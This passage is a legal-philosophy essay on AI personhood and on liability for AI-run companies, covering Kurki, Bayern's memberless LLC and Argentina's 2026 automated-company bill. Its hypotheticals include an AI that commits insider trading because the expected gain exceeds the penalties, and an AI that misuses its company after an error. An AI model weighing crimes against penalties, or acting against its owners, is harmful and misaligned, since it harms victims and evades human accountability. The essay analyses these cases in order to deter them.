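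Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, would probably say that the company is the person. They distinguish persons the law recognises, such as human beings, from persons it constitutes, such as corporations. They list Kurki among writers on AI who sometimes blur important distinctions. They say that when a river becomes a legal person, the person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. By the same reasoning, Bayern's method would create a company, and the AI would remain an object.

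Kurki could answer that a company in this sense is only a platform, which needs someone to hold it, and that the AI is the only candidate once the LLC has no members or board. But Bayern's third step makes the AI's hardware and software the property of the LLC. If the AI is the person who holds everything in the LLC's platform, it owns itself and could presumably sell itself. That is an odd position for a legal person, given how important Kurki considers it that a legal person not be owned.

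### When the AI abandons its purpose

Suppose a programming error makes the AI use AI Inc. for something that harms the tycoon and everyone else, and nobody stops it. The AI is no longer carrying out a human project, so the original source of its claim-rights is gone. Kurki nevertheless says that it remains a legal person as long as the legal system recognises its contracts. Elisabeth still owes $5,000, and contracts would make little sense if some contractual duties were owed to no one. He adds that the legal system would probably be morally wrong to let such an AI enjoy the protections of legal personhood.

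This is hard to reconcile with Kurki's view of Hindu idols, some of which Indian law treats as legal persons that can own property. Kurki denies that they are legal persons, because an idol has no ultimate value, and he attributes the rights and duties to the human who administers its affairs. The runaway AI has no ultimate value either. Kurki replies that an idol has a human administrator, while AI Inc. has no one except the AI.

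An idol cannot sign anything, so without its human administrator there would be no new contracts to explain. The AI keeps making contracts, which is a reason to say that it exercises legal competences. But this doesn't explain why Elisabeth owes her duty to the AI. Kurki's usual answer depends on ultimate value or a human project, and neither is available to him here. His remaining argument is that someone must hold the right and there is no other candidate.

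He may not need that argument. If a charity's treasurer steals from it, people who owe the charity money still owe it. AI Inc. likewise still has the purpose the tycoon gave it, so we could say that Elisabeth owes the money for that purpose even while the AI is misusing its position. This would keep the claim-right tied to a human project, and it would make the AI look less like a person with rights of its own and more like a bad administrator whom nobody can remove.

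### Other ways to use the comparison

A rival, hybrid model applies all three traditional theories of the company to AI at once. An AI is like a real entity because it acts autonomously, like an association because people design, produce and use it, and like a creation of the law because only the state can give it legal powers. Under this model, the state should grant those powers only if society benefits. The model is based on the view that anything can be a legal person, which Kurki rejects, but it covers only systems with limited and well-defined tasks.

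The hybrid model also treats high autonomy as a possible reason to refuse personhood, because the risks grow with it. For Kurki, the ability to act like a human in business makes an AI a plausible contracting party. These positions are compatible because he asks what can be a legal person, while the hybrid model mostly concerns what should be one. The model is useful for keeping track of the people behind an AI. It is less useful for distinguishing the bank's subsidiary from Bayern's LLC, because in both cases the AI acts autonomously, humans designed it and the state registered the company.

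Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, draws on German law to propose giving autonomous systems partial legal capacity, a status halfway between thing and person. German law already gives something like it to companies that founders have set up but not yet registered. An AI would get only the legal capacities that its function as a "sophisticated servant" requires. An AI that orders stock might be able to make purchase contracts, and no one would have to justify its lack of constitutional rights.

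Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, argues that this proposal works only if legal personhood is something like Kurki's bundle, so that partial capacity is a smaller bundle. But she thinks any threshold looks arbitrary because the bundle has no sharp border. She prefers to think of personhood as a gradient, on which an entity's place depends on both the number and the kinds of rights and duties it has. She also suggests public registries of what each AI is for and what it may do, to prevent abuse.

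The gradient describes partial cases well, but the problem remains because Mocanu accepts that there are thresholds too. Kurki's scales also raise the question of who owns the AI, which partial capacity doesn't settle. If the operator can switch the AI off and keep its earnings, Kurki would probably call the arrangement another peculium, however many capacities the AI has.

Kurki's current research includes the middle option, in which the AI is a representative. He leads a five-year project in Helsinki that aims to develop a single framework for all kinds of legal agency, including that of children, people with disabilities, animals, groups and AI. The European Research Council is funding it with €1.5 million. In the University of Helsinki's *Defining legal agency*, he asks whether an AI could one day be a full legal representative, like someone appointed to make agreements for another person,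 and whether it should be allowed to act independently on the stock exchange.

Putting AI and disability in one framework may be difficult. One argument against guardianship is that people have a right to make bad decisions, and Kurki remarks that people the law recognises as agents make them all the time. Most adults can sign contracts without first showing that they are reliable, whereas his test for AI is almost entirely about reliability. He could defend the difference by saying that an adult's freedom to contract matters for her own sake. An AI without ultimate value has no such claim, so the case for letting it sign has to rest on the interests of the people who would deal with it or profit from it.

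## How to trace who answers for harm done by an AI-run company

If the AI in charge of AI Inc. injures someone or cheats a supplier, the victim will want to know who has to pay. This is the subject of the third scale in Kurki's 2023 book, the independency of responsibility, which he describes as a question of "where the buck stops".

| Level | Who answers for harm the AI causes |
|---|---|
| Assimilation | The owner or operator, because the law treats whatever the AI does as their act |
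| Partial responsibility | The AI in some cases and someone else, such as its programmers, in others |
| Full responsibility | The AI in virtually all cases |

Even at the highest level there can be exceptions, as there are for human adults. Someone who tricks an adult into doing harm, for example, may have to answer for it. The law could also make the AI liable only if it was at fault.

Full responsibility doesn't help victims much without some separateness, because an AI can pay compensation only if it also controls a legal platform with assets in it. Kurki mentions insurance as another solution, along with no-fault schemes, which pay victims under a statute even if nobody is to blame. Neither requires the AI to be a legal person.

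### Can punishing an AI make sense?

Kurki argues that punishing an AI can make sense, but mostly leaves aside whether and when courts should do it. His main example in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* is an AI that owns property and trades in shares. It calculates that insider trading will earn it more than the expected penalties. The authorities catch it, and it has to pay large fines and compensate the people who lost money, while its designers pay nothing.

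Kurki doubts that the "angelic ideal" of AIs that cannot break the law would work, although it would be simpler. A programmer may refuse to build an AI that way, and an AI that tries to obey the law can still misunderstand it. Ignorance of the law is usually no excuse for people, so Kurki suggests that an AI should perhaps also face sanctions for such mistakes, or at least pay for the harm.

An AI that weighs penalties against gains will commit fewer crimes if the penalties go up, even if it feels no guilt or fear. Deterrence therefore makes sense for such an AI, although the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer makes little sense. Kurki likewise says in the University of Helsinki's *Can artificial intelligence be sued?*, first published in Finnish in the university's magazine in 2019, that atonement means nothing to an AI but deterrents "could maybe even work".

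Fines only work if the AI owns something, but a court could also have the AI disabled. This sanction would work even for an AI with duties and no property, a position Kurki compares to that of slaves in the American South. The AI could lack any wish to survive, as long as it recognises that it can't achieve its goals once it is switched off. In the 2023 book, Kurki adds two more sanctions, reprogramming and "forced labour", meaning making the system work for a specific purpose.

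Many people would hold the programmers or owners responsible rather than the AI, since they made the AI what it is. Kurki agrees that they can be responsible if they intentionally created an AI that commits crimes. For other cases, he replies that people easily overestimate how well programmers can predict what an AI will do, especially one that learns by itself. He adds that owners might benefit from their AIs' criminal liability as much as anyone else, because a robot willing to break basic laws might treat its owner as an obstacle.

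This is a good reason not to blame programmers for everything, but a weaker reason to excuse owners. An owner chose to use the AI and keeps the profits, and the law can make her pay without proof that she could have predicted the harm. The bank in the earlier example has to honour every trade its software makes, however surprising. The philosopher Raul Hakli, who is also interviewed in the University of Helsinki article, goes further and says that we should never hand responsibility over to software, because programmers set its goals and it doesn't control its actions in the sense that responsibility requires. He worries that people will use the computer's decision as an excuse. Kurki could accept Hakli's view of moral responsibility, since his own argument is only about legal sanctions and their effects.

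### A fine the company cannot pay

According to the same article, banks currently answer for the trades their algorithms make, but there has been speculation in the United States about splitting an algorithm off into an independent company that could go bankrupt if necessary, leaving nobody responsible for its decisions. These are the journalist's words, not a quotation from Kurki. In his 2019 book, he says only that a bank could reduce its risks with an AI-run subsidiary. The claim that nobody would be responsible is also not quite true, since the company itself would be liable until its money ran out.

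In an invented example that is not Kurki's, an AI runs a company with $1 million in assets and can make $2 million by insider trading, with a 25 per cent chance of getting caught. If the AI maximises expected profit, only a fine of more than $8 million will deter it, because a quarter of the fine must exceed the $2 million gain. But the authorities can collect at most $3 million, the original $1 million plus the illegal gain. The expected fine is then $750,000, so the crime still earns $1.25 million on average.

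Suppose the law sets the fine at $9 million, which would be enough if the company could pay it. Whether anyone pays the full amount depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who pays the $9 million | Average result of the crime |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is a tool of a large bank | The bank pays all of it | A loss of $250,000 |
| The AI runs the bank's subsidiary | The subsidiary pays $3 million and the rest goes unpaid | A gain of $1.25 million |
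| The AI runs a memberless company | The company pays $3 million and has no owner who could pay the rest | A gain of $1.25 million |

The state bears the $6 million shortfall if it is an unpaid fine, and the people the AI cheated bear it if it is unpaid compensation. The crime becomes more profitable if the subsidiary pays the $2 million to the bank as a dividend before anyone notices. Unless a court recovers the dividend, the authorities can then collect only $1 million, and the crime makes an average profit of $1.75 million.

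A company run by humans could not pay the $9 million either. But a court can send human managers to prison, which may deter them even if the company has no money. There are several ways to make up for this when an AI is in charge:

- **Disabling the AI.** The AI stands to lose its future profits as well as the $3 million. For the crime to be a bad bet, those profits would have to be worth more than $5 million, which is a lot for a company with $1 million in assets. The threat will not deter an AI that only wants to earn a certain sum once and pass it on. It also doesn't compensate anyone.
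- **Insurance.** This works well for accidents. Insurers often refuse to cover deliberate crimes, and if they did cover them, the AI would have less to fear from a fine.
- **Minimum capital.** If a crime brings in *G* and the chance of getting caught is *p*, the fine must exceed *G/p*, while the company can pay only its assets plus *G*. Its assets must therefore exceed *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. That is $6 million in the example, and it rises to $18 million if the chance of getting caught is only 10 per cent. Such a rule would keep many harmless companies from starting.
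- **Looking through the company.** A court can sometimes ignore the separation between a company and its owners and make the owners pay. This would close the gap for the subsidiary, as long as the bank has the money. It would do nothing about the memberless company unless the court could go after the founder, for instance because she meant the AI to commit crimes.

Catching more offenders would also help, because the $3 million the company can pay is enough to deter the AI if the chance of getting caught is above two in three.

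None of these measures works in every case. Insurance and minimum capital are the most useful for accident victims, and looking through the company is the most useful against an owner who uses an AI as a front. The memberless company is the hardest case because there may be no one left to deter except the AI.

### The argument about abuse

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant make a general case against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They think people would use AI persons to shield themselves from liability, and that AI persons could violate others' rights without anyone being able to hold them to account. One of their precedents is the International Tin Council, which states set up to stabilise the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985 with huge debts, and English courts ruled that its creditors could not recover them from the member states.

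Kurki calls their account "rather sophisticated" but notes that they seem to assume more or less anything can be a legal person. He rejects this assumption, but their worry remains, because the bank's subsidiary shields the bank even though, on Kurki's theory, the AI running the subsidiary is not a legal person.

Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), expects AI-controlled companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control. He adds that a company can easily move to a place with looser rules and that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. The insider-trading example supports part of his argument, since the AI cannot go to prison and its company cannot pay a large enough fine. But the AI in that example cares only about profit. Whether AI-run companies would turn to crime depends on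 what goals people give the AIs and how reliably the AIs pursue those goals.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes, in a passage Kurki quotes, that one reason for recognising AI systems as persons is to have "someone to blame when things go wrong". This is supposed to fill accountability gaps, which arise when an AI acts so fast, so independently or so opaquely that no human seems to be at fault. But Chesterman concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020) that although most legal systems could create such persons, the usual arguments don't show that they should. An AI person would fill the gap only if it had enough money to pay for the harm. If it had none, it could widen the gap, because the owner could blame the AI.

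Carla Reyes is more open to the idea. In *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021), she argues that when lawmakers decide which rights to give businesses that run entirely on computer code, they should look at how people actually use the technology. This leads to a limited personhood, which is easy to describe on the Bundle Theory. For example, a legislature could let such a business own property and be sued without giving it constitutional rights. But the business would still need enough assets to pay for the harm it causes.

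### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

In May 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. He and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it in the Financial Times on 4 June. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, the bill's centrepiece is the "non-human corporation", a company that AI agents or robots operate, with or without human shareholders.

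Article 14 of the government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines a company as "automated" if AI agents or autonomous algorithms carry out its business and it needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. The company must include "Automatizada" in its name. If its AI causes damage, the company answers for it with its own assets.

Other articles affect who pays when those assets run out:

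- Article 1 requires one or more persons to form a company, though a member can itself be a company.
- Article 18 limits the members' liability to what they promised to put in, even if the company owes wages or taxes.
- Article 3 lets courts look through a company that someone uses to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. Nobody has to prove an intent to defraud, but the article tells courts to apply the rule narrowly.
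- Article 17 requires the dissolution of a company whose main and continuing business is crime. Its members and managers then share liability for its debts, except for members who can show good faith.

Kurki's books predate the bill, but his scales can be applied to the draft. Article 14 makes the company liable, not the AI, and the members own the company. An automated company is therefore much like the bank's subsidiary, and the AI is not a legal person. A single insider trade is not a continuing criminal business, so if the company in the invented example were Argentine, the crime would still earn $1.25 million on average unless a court used article 3.

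The bill also creates a type of company based on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose rules run as code on a blockchain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that even this most autonomous form needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. But the promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered, so anyone the company harms after that can't rely on it.

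Milei mainly argues that AI systems that use their own judgment in unpredictable environments cannot exist without limited liability. He compares the bill to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and credits limited liability with making the Industrial Revolution possible. He also cites *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership. Members of a general partnership are personally liable for its debts, so someone with a small stake could lose her savings because of code she didn't write. Milei adds that companies would have to disclose who ultimately owns them.

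This is a strong argument about investors and about suppliers, who can ask for payment in advance if they don't trust an AI. It is weaker for people who never chose to deal with the company, such as a cyclist hit by its delivery vehicle. If nobody can predict what the AI will do, investors have a reason to want limited liability, but everyone else has a reason to want someone with enough money to pay for the harm.

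Sturzenegger told the Senate in June that there is no reason to think AI-run companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). He may be right about how often they will cause harm, but that doesn't determine who pays for it. Objections at the hearing concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs, according to Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial*, reports that an engineer on X called the plan "programmed impunity" and that experts who spoke to the news agency EFE called it a "laboratory of artificial impunity". In La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026), Senator Daniel Bensusán objects that nobody would answer for the harm. That overstates the problem,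 because the company would answer for it, but a victim whose losses exceed the company's assets may be little better off.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the Financial Times on 8 June. According to PYMNTS's summary, he warned that legal status for companies run by non-human agents would give those agents an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems. A country that did this could become an "AI-state" governed by non-human corporations. Harari's objection is about power, so insurance and minimum capital would not address it. An AI company that paid every fine could still buy newspapers or lobby politicians. Supporters can reply that human owners already use companies in these ways, and that article 14 leaves the owners in place. The strength of this reply depends on whether the owners actually supervise the AI.

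The governing party revived the Senate committee debate on the bill on 11 August, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, and the committee was still discussing it on 19 August. In early October, Abel (2026), in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*, still described it as a bill. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also provides for automated companies but would require every company to have at least one identifiable responsible human who lives in Argentina. That would give victims someone to find, but whether they were paid would still depend on that person's liability and assets.

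### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have instead passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals and elements of the environment, and a 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. These laws would rule out the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament had in mind, but they would probably not affect an AI-run subsidiary, because the legal person there is a company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed AI-run companies more directly, since it would also have barred AI systems from serving as directors or managers.

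In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. The memberless company clearly illustrates this risk, but banning AI personhood would not be enough to prevent it. Even if the AI had no rights, the owner of an automated company in Argentina could avoid paying for most of the harm the company did, because limited liability would protect her as it protects the owners of ordinary companies.
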